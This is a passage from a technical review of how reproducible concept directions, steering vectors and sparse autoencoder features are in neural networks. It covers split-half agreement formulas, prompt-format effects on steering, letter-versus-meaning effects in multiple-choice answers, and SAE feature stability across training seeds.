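The Yoruba probes all performed better than chance, even in the model where agreement was only 0.101. For that model, if we treat the pairs as independent, the formula gives k ≈ 5 for English and k ≈ 270 for Yoruba. Reaching an agreement of 0.95 would take about 100 English or 5,000 Yoruba pairs per half. The Yoruba figure is very rough, because the 95% interval for the measured agreement of 0.101 runs from −0.10 to 0.30.

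The ranking of the languages is more certain than the individual values. Said and colleagues repeated the analysis with twenty ways of dividing the topics. Agreement was higher for English than for Hausa, and higher for Hausa than for Yoruba, in all 77 comparisons with a result for every language. Over the same divisions, agreement for Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B ranged from −0.117 to 0.275. The tokenizers split Yoruba words into more pieces than English ones (2.6–2.9 tokens per word against 1.1), but three languages are too few to show that this caused the difference, and the languages also differ in how much of their text was in the models' training data.

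In every model, the English and Hausa directions each agreed better across redraws when they were computed from the last token's activation than from the average over all tokens. For English in Gemma 4 12B, agreement was 0.804 with the last token and 0.473 with the average.

Differences of means were more stable than probe weights in all 23 combinations of model, language and readout that Said and colleagues could compare. For English in Gemma 4 E2B, agreement between the halves was 0.858 for differences of means and 0.516 for probe weights. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E4B, the figures were 0.764 and 0.292. The 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in 17 of the 23 cases. The comparison somewhat favours differences of means, because the researchers chose each layer by how well the halves agreed for that estimator and used one fixed penalty for all the probes.

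A 24th combination, AfroLlama on Yoruba text with activations averaged over tokens, is missing because its most reproducible direction measured sentence length. A surface property that differs consistently between the two sides of the pairs has a small k, so choosing layers by agreement can favour it. Said and colleagues therefore rejected any layer whose direction had a cosine of 0.15 or more with length, and no layer passed here. A limit of 0.20 would have admitted a layer with an agreement of 0.385.

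### What the two halves have in common

The formula assumes independent pairs, but pairs on the same topic share vocabulary and subject matter. With T topics and m pairs on each, the noise in the mean difference has an expected squared length of

V_topic / T + V_pair / (Tm)

where V_topic is the variance between topics and V_pair is the variance between pairs on one topic. Writing more pairs per topic reduces only the second term. If both halves contain the same topics, they also share the topic noise, and their agreement overstates how well the direction would reproduce on new topics. Said and colleagues avoided this by keeping all four pairs on a topic in the same half. However, each of their three writers per language covered a separate block of topics, so the results can't separate the effect of the topic from that of the writer.

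*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) built emotion directions in a speech model from recordings by ten speakers, then compared directions from two groups with no speakers in common. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, while the cosine between anger and surprise was 0.60. The two happiness directions had a cosine of 0.60, and the cosine between happiness and surprise was 0.59. For both emotions, surprise was therefore almost as close as the same emotion from other speakers. When directions came from the same speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions was due to the shared voices.

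Comparing two halves of a dataset can't reveal the effect of anything the halves share. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* had two language models write contrasting texts for six concepts from identical prompts. Within each model's texts, directions from the two halves had an average cosine of about 0.95, which implies a reliability of 0.97. Directions from different models' texts had an average cosine of 0.67, and for repetition the cosine was −0.25. More text from the same two models would not have removed this disagreement.

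### How overlapping samples raise the cosine

Researchers sometimes test stability by leaving out a small part of the data and refitting. The resulting samples have most of their examples in common, so they also share most of their noise. If two equal-sized samples have a proportion q of their pairs in common, the expected cosine between their mean differences is

q + (1 − q)r

where r is the agreement between separate samples of that size. With q = 0.8, estimates that contain nothing but noise would already have a cosine of 0.8.

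*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted each of 150 probes five times, leaving out a different fold of the data each time, and reports the cosine between the two least similar versions. The median for probe weights was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for differences of means. If the folds are equal, any two versions share three quarters of their training data. The formula then implies that agreement between separate samples would be about 0.3 for probe weights and 0.96 for differences of means. A cosine of 0.82 is therefore much weaker evidence of stability than it looks, even though the formula applies only loosely to probe weights, which are not averages, and the least similar pair understates typical agreement.

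Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how many pairs are needed to estimate a difference-of-means vector. He used 36 datasets on the behaviour and personality of AI assistants, with activations from Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each dataset, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 of each size. For most datasets, the cosine similarity to the reference was above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150. He concluded that about 150 pairs are usually enough.

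Braun drew the subsets from the same 500 pairs, so each subset shared some of its noise with the reference. For a subset of n pairs, the expected cosine is

√[(1 + k/500) / (1 + k/n)]

With no true difference, k is infinite and this becomes √(n/500), which is 0.45 for 100 pairs. A cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs implies k ≈ 31, so two separate samples of 100 would have a cosine of only 0.76 with each other. Most of that drop comes from comparing two noisy estimates instead of a noisy one and a much less noisy one. The shared pairs explain little of it, since a subset of 100 would have a cosine of 0.87 even with the exact target. For most of the datasets, then, Braun's result supports a k no higher than about 30. Two separate samples of 250 pairs, his default size, would have a cosine of about 0.89 or higher.

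Braun also found that the vectors converged faster on datasets where steering worked better, and that the activation differences in these datasets pointed in more similar directions. Setting n = 1 in the formula gives an expected cosine of roughly 1/(1 + k) between two individual differences. A low k therefore implies both similar differences and fast convergence, so the two observations are not independent evidence about why steering works. He also found that different types of prompt produced distinct directions for the same behaviour, which a test with only one prompt type could not have shown.

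### Redrawing only the random examples

Research on image classifiers often contrasts a concept with random examples instead of an opposite. A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates, say, 50 striped images from N random ones. Wenkmann and Garreau's 1/N rule for the variance of such a vector holds the concept examples fixed. For logistic regression, it rests on four assumptions:

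- The random examples lie on every side of the average concept example.
- The classifier's constant term adjusts at a steady rate as the random examples come to outnumber the concept examples.
- The weights converge to a fixed vector.
- The random activations do not have heavy tails.

The theorem therefore assumes that the vector converges and shows how fast. For a difference of means, the result is exact and requires only independent random examples with finite variance. The vector's total variance is then V_z/N, where V_z is the total variance of the random activations.

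If the concept examples change as well, their noise adds a second term:

V_x / n + V_z / N

Here V_x is the total variance of the concept activations and n is the number of concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau give 50 as the average number of examples per concept in one widely used image dataset. If n = 50 and V_x = V_z, going from 50 random examples to an unlimited number would only halve the variance. In a separate experiment, they varied the number of concept examples, and the vectors generally became more stable as that number grew.

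They tested the 1/N rule on images, tables of personal data, text, and models that combine images and text. For each value of N from 10 to 300, they computed 50 vectors from different random examples, measured their total variance, and repeated the procedure ten times. They then fitted curves of the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that would remain with unlimited random examples. At two layers of an image classifier, b was 0.01 and almost zero for differences of means, 0.10 and 0.06 for logistic regression, and 0.49 and 0.54 for a classifier trained with hinge loss. Hinge loss penalises only examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or close to it, and the original software for concept activation vectors uses it by default. At N = 300, the a/N term for that classifier was only about 0.01, so almost all the variance was in b. Randomness in the fitting procedure may explain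 part of b.

On the tabular data, the difference of means varied least for any given amount of computation. It takes one pass over the activations, while the classifiers need repeated adjustments. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend that anyone who needs a stable direction use it with as many random examples as their computing resources allow.

For a score that researchers often compute from the vector, they instead recommend averaging the results from s separate sets of random examples, which reduces the variance by a factor of s. This score is the share of images of one class, such as zebras, for which a small step along the concept vector raises the model's output for that class. A share of 0.5 indicates no consistent effect. As N grew, the vector and the estimated effect for each image became more stable, but the variance of the score usually levelled off, because the score counts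 only the sign of each effect. If the true effect for an image is zero, its estimated sign remains random however large N becomes. Many of these signs can change together, since they all depend on the same vector. The same problem could affect any result that counts how many cases exceed a threshold, if many cases lie close to it.

### Do the estimators converge on the same vector?

Wenkmann and Garreau also report that different estimators gave very similar vectors. Their own equations for the limit help to reconcile this with the disagreements that other studies found. If the random activations are Gaussian with covariance Σ, those equations imply that the logistic weights converge to

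(Σ + (λ/n) I)⁻¹ δ

where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, n is the number of concept examples and δ is the difference between the concept average and the random average. This has the same form as the regularised discriminant, so it lies close to the difference of means when the penalty is strong and can lie far from it when the penalty is weak. Similar vectors in one set of experiments therefore don't show that the estimators share a target in general.

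*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* found that probe weights and differences of means point in clearly different directions in two language models. It multiplied the probe weights by the covariance of the activations to get "activation patterns". These patterns had a median cosine of 0.99 with the differences of means, but the original weights had a median cosine with the patterns of only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. We would expect this if the probe weights were roughly Σ⁻¹δ, the inverse covariance of the activations times the difference of means, because multiplying by the covariance cancels the inverse.

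### Penalties and inverse covariances

A stronger penalty can also make a probe less noisy. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose the strength of a squared penalty for each model, layer and concept to maximize validation accuracy. They compared this with a fixed penalty on three models and six datasets, refitting the probe at each layer 20 times with a random 20% of the data removed each time. The median cosine between runs was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without. Tuning improved stability in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset.

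Two of these runs share about 80% of their data, so differences of means would have a cosine of 0.8 from noise alone. If the same rule held for probes, the medians of 0.90 and 0.81 would correspond to agreement of about 0.5 and 0.05 between separate samples. These rough conversions suggest that tuning helps more than the gap between the medians shows, and that even the tuned probes were far from stable. Differences of means were more stable on average than the tuned probes, but 7 percentage points less accurate across layers.

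Gao and colleagues explain the effect of the penalty with a Gaussian model in which the number of examples is comparable to the number of dimensions. They split the estimated weights into a part of length α along the true direction and a perpendicular part of length σ, which is noise. Agreement between probes from independent samples is then approximately

α² / (α² + σ²)

This has the same form as n/(n + k), with σ²/α² in place of k/n. In their model, accuracy also depends on α/σ, so the penalty that gives the highest accuracy also gives the most reproducible direction. This result assumes equal scatter in all directions. When the scatter is uneven, a stronger penalty also moves the direction the probe estimates towards the difference of means, so the probe may become more stable partly because it is estimating something different.

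Linear discriminants have an additional source of noise, because they use an estimate of Σ⁻¹. Suppose we knew δ exactly and had to estimate only Σ, from m activations with equal scatter in all d dimensions. For large d and m, standard results on random matrices give an expected cosine between two such discriminants of

1 − d/m

With d = 4,096, two discriminants each computed from 8,192 activations would have an agreement of only 0.5. Raising the agreement to 0.95 would take about 82,000 activations for each.

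In LEACE, this extra noise affects the vector used to compute how much to subtract, but not the vector that is subtracted. The guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the concept holds exactly for the activations used to fit the edit. On new activations, sampling error will usually leave a small difference between the class averages.

### Stopping too early, and agreeing on scores but not on vectors

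Accuracy on held-out data can fail to show that training stopped too early. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, the directions of shared user preferences learned from some pairs of random seeds had a cosine of only 0.68 after 1,500 training steps. After 10,000 steps, the directions from all seeds agreed almost perfectly, yet accuracy on held-out preferences had risen only from 0.680 to 0.681.

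Even the converged direction depended on the data. Splitting the conversations differently into training and test sets lowered the cosine between directions to 0.865, even though the training sets still overlapped. Agreement between directions from separate halves of the users was 0.372. The Spearman–Brown correction raises this to 0.54 for the full set, if the formula, which is meant for averages, also applies to this estimator.

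The two halves nevertheless made almost the same predictions. On held-out data from the second half, the direction from the first half was 67.0% accurate and the second half's own direction was 67.2% accurate. The scores from the two directions had a correlation of 0.924. A cosine treats all axes equally, while the correlation between the scores from directions a and b also depends on the covariance Σ of the data:

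aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

For example, suppose the data have a variance of 12 on the horizontal axis and 1 on the vertical axis. The directions (3, 2) and (3, −2) have a cosine of 0.38, but their scores have a correlation of 0.93 because the directions differ only on the vertical axis, where the data vary little. Similarly, the directions from the two halves of the users may differ mainly along axes that hardly affect the scores. If so, either half would support the same claim about which responses people prefer. A claim about the angle between the shared direction and a named concept is much less certain, because the angle depends on the whole vector.

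## How much does a direction depend on prompt wording and format?

Changing the prompt format, unlike redrawing the examples, can change the target direction itself, because it changes how the two sets of activations differ apart from the concept.

Different ways of prompting for the same concept could give different directions, even with unlimited questions. Suppose we want a direction for preferring small immediate rewards over larger later ones. We could ask a multiple-choice question, append the letter of the impatient or the patient answer, and record the activation at that letter. At that point the model has read an answer and is about to predict the closing bracket. Alternatively, we could leave the answer blank, instruct the model to be impatient in one prompt and patient in the other, and record the activation at the last token, where the model is about to choose a letter. We could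 also replace the instructions with worked examples, but their wording would affect the direction too.

We can write the target for format f as

δ_f = c + u_f

where c is the component that all the formats share and u_f is specific to format f. If the specific parts are perpendicular to c and to each other, and all have the same length, the cosine between two formats is

‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖u‖²)

### Wording that creates the contrast

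Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance of his evaluation-awareness directions to a component common to all 36 contrasts, 39.9% to the wording that announces a test, and 31.5% to the wording that suggests ordinary use. Adding the shares that two contrasts have in common gives their expected cosine, which is about 0.67 if they share the test wording, 0.59 if they share the ordinary-use wording, and 0.27 if they share neither. Averaging these values over all pairs of contrasts gives 0.375, the cosine he measured across wordings. Two teams that each write all their own prompts would share neither wording, so they should expect a cosine closer to 0.27.

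Noël averaged activations over the whole prompt, so the tokens of the wording itself might have dominated the result. But when he used only the last token, the average cosine between directions from different wordings was still just 0.352.

Scherbakov and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They presented their stories to one model in five formats, such as plain text, a user's message, or the model's own reply. The cosines between directions from different formats, averaged over 1,036 concepts, were about 0.92 to 0.97. Wording seems to matter far more when it creates the contrast than when it surrounds the contrasted text. In Noël's design, only the wording differed between the two sides of the contrast. Scherbakov and colleagues kept the text around the story the same on both sides, so its direct contribution cancelled in the subtraction, and they averaged activations over story tokens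 only.

### Steering under changed prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about prompts in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. For a Llama and a Qwen chat model, they built difference-of-means vectors from 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly on the behaviour and opinions of AI assistants. They then applied the vectors to prompts with different instructions, some encouraging the behaviour and some discouraging it. For each dataset, they measured how steeply the model's preference for the answer matching the behaviour rose with steering strength.

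The ranking of the datasets by this slope stayed largely the same when the prompt changed, with a Spearman correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen, so datasets that were easy to steer tended to stay easy. Steering was weaker on average under the new prompts, especially in Qwen. The correlations also don't show that steering worked on each prompt. Even without a change of prompt, steering moved almost half of the inputs in some datasets away from the intended behaviour.

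The answer labels explained part of this. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that A and B were the matching answer equally often, but in many datasets steering still worked better towards one letter than the other. Balancing stops a constant difference between A and B from entering the vector, but the vector's effect can still depend on the letter.

### Seven prompt types for the same behaviours

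Braun tested whether better prompts would make steering more reliable, using 36 of these datasets and the same Llama model. He varied whether each prompt included an appended answer, an instruction, and five worked examples. These elements combine into seven usable prompt types, since a prompt with none of them would be identical on both sides of the contrast. For each dataset, he built one vector per prompt type from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions.

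| Prompt types compared | Cosines between their vectors |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| Four with the answer appended | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Three with the answer appended and an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| Three without the answer appended | 0.32 to 0.44 |

Noise could produce cosines this low in small samples, but it cannot explain the values at 250 pairs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) warn in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, that 5 to 30 examples are too few to distinguish the prompt types. For prompts with an instruction and no appended answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector in most datasets. Every question in a dataset came with the same pair of opposing instructions, so their wording affected every pair in the same way.

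All seven types raised the model's average preference for the matching answer by similar amounts, even though their directions differed, and none was consistently best. Even perpendicular vectors can have the same effect on a score, because the score can increase equally along both.

The effects were also strongly correlated across datasets, above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and vectors from worked examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others. Two prompt types can therefore have the same average effect while succeeding on different questions. Depending on the prompt type, the effect was in the wrong direction for 29–43% of the questions. This share was 9.5–22.5% in the six most steerable datasets and about half in the six least steerable.

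Braun's results confirm Tan and colleagues' finding that steering success depends mostly on the dataset, but he revises their explanation. He treats the bias towards particular answer tokens as one case of a wider problem, that activation differences within a dataset point in different directions. He concludes that better training prompts are unlikely to fix unreliable steering.

That conclusion rests on one model. Braun also tested every vector on the same multiple-choice format, which may favour vectors built from that format, so results could differ in open-ended text. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) studied function vectors, which combine the outputs of a few attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens). For the same concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular, even when they were built only from heads that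 mattered in every format.

### The meaning of an answer or its letter

A vector built from multiple-choice answers may raise a score because it steers the model towards the intended judgement, a particular letter, or a particular place in the list. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities using NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given context. For instance, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer.

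They built directions for three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected) in four models, always using the label A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They kept each direction fixed and changed only how the model had to answer. To score a format, they measured how much steering changed the model's preference for the target label over the starting label, subtracted the average effect of five random directions of equal length, and divided the result by the standard deviation across test pairs.

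| Answer format | Mean standardised effect |
|---|---|
| Original letters | 4.94 |
| Reversed letters (A for expected, C for taboo) | 0.00 |
| Direct answers (the label words) | 5.49 |
| Opaque answers (made-up codewords) | 4.71 |

Each format's result is divided by its own standard deviation, so 5.49 does not show that steering was stronger with words than with letters. The zero is the informative result. To help interpret it, the next table compares the change in favour of the correct meaning with the change in favour of the letters that the labels had originally. It covers all six ways to assign the labels and gives the changes before division by the standard deviation.

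| Labels on A, B and C | Change towards the meaning | Change towards the original letters |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 2.18 | 4.13 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 0.56 | 3.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo (reversed) | 0.02 | 3.19 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | −0.97 | 3.07 |

With reversed letters, steering still had a large effect, but on the letters rather than their meanings. A direction that affected only letters would have an average score of zero here. Suppose each direction raises the target label's original letter by half a unit and lowers the starting label's original letter by the same amount. The direction from taboo to expected then raises C and lowers A. After the reversal, A means expected and C means taboo, so the meaning score changes by −1. The direction from taboo to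 normal raises B and lowers A, which changes the meaning score by +½. The direction from normal to expected also gives +½, so the three average to zero. This account predicts a positive score in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and contrast, and Gao and colleagues found 6 to 8, depending on the random direction they subtracted.

The directions may still have some component for meaning despite the zero. If we assume that the effects of letters and meaning add, the three assignments that swap two labels give average effects of about 3.6 for letters and 0.9 for meaning. Those values predict 4.5 for the original assignment, close to the measured 4.63. By this rough estimate, about four fifths of the original gain came from the letters or their positions.

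The large effects with words and codewords must also have a cause other than letters. List position can't be that cause, because both formats listed the labels in reverse order. Steering pushed the models more strongly towards "expected", but when Gao and colleagues compared pairs of contexts for the same behaviour, it did not help the models judge which context deserved the higher label.

To separate the effect of letters from that of list positions, the researchers also shuffled the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the effect followed the identifier's place in its sequence (C, Z or 3) more than its row, although it was weaker with the new identifiers. In Qwen, the effect followed meaning more than identifiers. Results also varied by task. On a dataset of moral judgements about actions, the effect followed meaning more than identifiers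 on average under every reassignment.

A small part of each direction produced nearly all of the letter effect. The model's choice among letters was most sensitive to a part that had 15.4% of the squared length and retained 96.3% of the effect. The remainder retained 1.0%, although its cosine with the full direction was about 0.92 (the square root of 0.846). Two directions can therefore have a high cosine similarity and still differ almost completely in their effect on a particular score.

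### When averaging over formats helps

Averaging directions from several formats preserves the shared component c and shrinks the format-specific parts, if those are unrelated. Let r be the cosine between directions from two single formats. By the general form of the Spearman–Brown correction, two averages, each over F different formats, have an expected cosine of

F r / (1 + (F − 1) r)

If r is 0.27, as we would expect for Noël's contrasts with no wording in common, two averages of six formats each would have a similarity of 0.69, and reaching 0.95 would take about 50 formats per average. If r is 0.07, the lowest value in Braun's comparison, reaching 0.95 would take about 250. If r is zero, the formats share no component, so averaging cannot recover one.

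Noël found a similar pattern when he used the directions to compare how well four models separate test prompts from ordinary ones. He estimated how much of the variance in such comparisons reflects consistent differences between models. With one wording, this share would reach only 0.021 even with unlimited test items, because different wordings rank the models differently. With unlimited wordings, it would reach 0.541.

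Averaging also preserves any unwanted feature that the formats share. A direction averaged over many multiple-choice templates could still represent choosing a particular letter if that letter always labels the concept. Gao and colleagues avoided this by averaging over all six assignments of labels to letters. The gain with the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, while the gain with direct answers rose from 2.85 to 3.91. Preference for letters over meaning fell in all four models, but Mistral still favoured letters slightly.

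### Testing on held-out formats

We can check whether formats share a useful component by fitting the direction on all but one format, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each format. We then compare each result with that of a direction fitted to other examples in the left-out format. If both directions work equally well, the shared component is enough for the task. If the direction from the other formats fails, adding more examples in those formats is unlikely to help.

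At least one test format should also separate the concept from the format it usually appears in. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) did this by rewriting deployment prompts in the format of a benchmark. A standard probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Training on data in which format no longer predicted context reduced the error to 7.2%. A probe can therefore learn not to rely on the formats in its training data, but testing whether this extends to new formats requires one that was absent from training.

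Statistical adjustment is a weaker substitute for data in a common format. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) found that input format alone was enough for a probe to separate types of reasoning perfectly. The paper recommends removing format features by regression and probing what remains, but warns that removing everything the source dataset predicts may also remove the real signal. If each type of reasoning comes from its own dataset, regression cannot separate the effect of reasoning type from the effect of the dataset, and researchers need new data in which all types share a format.

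Scherbakov and colleagues left out one language, one genre or one story-writing model at a time, and the median AUROC on the omitted stories was at least 0.993. This is good evidence that the vectors detect the concepts across these kinds of story. But two directions with low cosine similarity can both classify well, so showing that the formats share one direction would also require fitting a direction to each format separately and reporting the cosines between them.

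## Do sparse autoencoder features survive a change of training seed?

Many sparse autoencoder (SAE) features do not survive a change of training seed, because they depend partly on the SAE's random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, varying only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the features appeared in both runs.

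### Training an SAE

The encoder computes how active each feature is on an activation h:

fⱼ = max(0, wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

The decoder adds up the decoder vectors dⱼ, weighted by fⱼ, to give a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

The second term, called an L1 penalty, keeps most features inactive. SAEs trained this way are called ReLU SAEs, after the ReLU function, max(0, ·). A TopK SAE has no such penalty and instead keeps the k most active features for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

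An SAE usually has many more features than the activations have dimensions, so it can often rebuild the same activation from different features. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition for uniqueness: if every set of 2m features is linearly independent, an activation has at most one exact decomposition into m or fewer of them. This condition applies to a fixed set of features, called a dictionary, but an SAE also has to learn its dictionary. Even if SAEs trained with different seeds learned the same dictionary, they might activate different features on the same input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that for some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by an equally accurate one that activates different features on some inputs.

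### Two runs in the same plane

Suppose that part of the activations lies in a plane and spreads evenly in all directions. Run A learns four features that point east, north, west and south. Run B learns four that point north-east, north-west, south-west and south-east. The activation (3, 1) then has two exact decompositions:

- Run A: 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)
- Run B: 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) + 1.41 × (0.71, −0.71)

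Both runs use at most two active features at a time, so a TopK SAE with k = 2 has zero error with either dictionary. The random initialization determines which one it learns. Both runs recover the plane, and ablating the whole plane has the same effect in both. The effect of ablating a single feature, however, depends on the dictionary. Removing the east feature from (3, 1) subtracts (3, 0), while removing the north-east feature subtracts (2, 2).

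If most activations lay close to the four compass points, the L1 penalty would be smaller for run A, because an activation near an axis needs less total activity when a feature points along that axis. The TopK error would still be zero for both runs. This may be one reason ReLU SAEs are more reproducible than TopK SAEs.

### Matching features and choosing a threshold

Two runs list their features in unrelated orders, so researchers first have to pair them up. They compute the cosine between every feature in one run and every feature in the other, then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, usually with a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm. Finally, they count the pairs above a threshold, often 0.7. Here is an invented example with three features per run:

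| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

The best pairing is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3. A2 is closest to B3, but pairing them would leave A3 with B2 and lower the total similarity. All three features count as shared at a threshold of 0.7, two (67%) at 0.73, and one (33%) at 0.8.

Two features that each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third can be perpendicular to each other. In Paulo and Belrose's data, most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar, so the exact threshold matters less than in the invented example.

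The matching rule can matter more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of features had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to a decoder vector from another run. Only 1.7% passed Paulo and Belrose's stricter test, which matches encoder and decoder vectors separately and requires both matchings to give the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

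Average agreement can also give a different impression from the share of features that match. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports that TopK SAEs on language-model activations can reach an average agreement of 0.80. That average could come from 70% of features matching perfectly and the other 30% having a cosine similarity of 0.33.

Even features with similar directions may be active on different inputs. Nelson and colleagues found an average decoder cosine of 0.81 between runs for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, but only 40% of the features active in either run on a given input were active in both.

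Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured what this means for interventions on two vision models. At the layer where the SAE sits, the squared difference between ablating a feature and ablating its match, relative to the squared size of the first ablation, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activities across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall activity. An error of 0 means that both ablations remove the same thing, and an error of 1 is what we would get by leaving the second model untouched. In the plane, every feature has a match with c = 0.71, so all four pass even the strict test at 0.7. But ρ is only 0.76 and r is 1, so the error is 0.93.

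Li allowed an error of up to 0.25, measured at the model's output. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. In the least reproducible setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed. Li tested image models, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose used their strict test throughout and trained every SAE on the same data in the same order. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. The lower figure for Llama 3 8B may therefore reflect both its larger SAE and the larger model.

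They also trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had accurate descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a feature will appear in another run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they computed the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a similar decoder vector, with a cosine of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if this share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. The average share was about 75%. This test is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder.

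The table compares types of SAE with 58 to 64 active features per input. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK SAEs are trained to reconstruct their input well at several values of k.

| SAE type | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 88% | 72% | 3% |
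| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Paulo and Belrose likewise found TopK SAEs less stable than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity. However, the ReLU SAE leaves 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK. More training does not remove the instability, since the unstable share of features in the TopK SAEs levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### What the unstable features contain

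Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effect of removing random sets of stable features from the reconstruction with that of removing sets of unstable features. They made the unstable sets four times as large because unstable features are less active. Removing the stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Descriptions of stable features more often concerned phrases and grammatical roles.

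Stable features thus carry most of the useful signal on ordinary text. But a safety-relevant concept may be rare in such text, and a feature that matters only in rare situations would hardly affect these averages.

The unstable features were more than noise. Their leading axes in one run accounted for nearly as much of the unstable features in another run as the second run's own axes did. This suggests that different runs divide the same region of activation space differently. But that region has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap a lot, so the match is weaker evidence than recovering a single plane would be.

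A synthetic model shows the mechanism more clearly. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary of 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 in generic directions and 20 confined to one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared across seeds only about 25% of the time. The subspace spanned by those features was still more similar across runs than expected by chance. The experiment shows that crowding features into a plane is enough to make them unstable, though unstable features in real models may also have other causes.

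### Weight regularisation and other remedies

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights, which favours small weights. They tested it on TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, an even smaller language model, with three seeds. Among features that had not collapsed, the share passing the strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%. The success rate of steering with features that had a valid description rose from 6.3% to 13.0%.

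But regularisation also made about 90% of the features collapse, leaving 1,699 out of 16,384. The number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller gain than in percentage terms. The steering result also leaves out 115 of the 300 features sampled from the regularised SAE, because they had no valid description. If we count those as failures, the success rate is 8.0%, which is not clearly different from 6.3%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small unregularised SAE for comparison.

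Another remedy is to replace the encoder. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation to find its feature activities. Across two vision and two language models, matched features had an average cosine of 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE types but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. Agreement between feature activities improved more, by 13.3% over the best SAE type. Training takes more computation, and the paper tested only small models.

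Researchers can also combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable and had almost the same reconstruction quality, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

### Three ways to build a concept direction from an SAE

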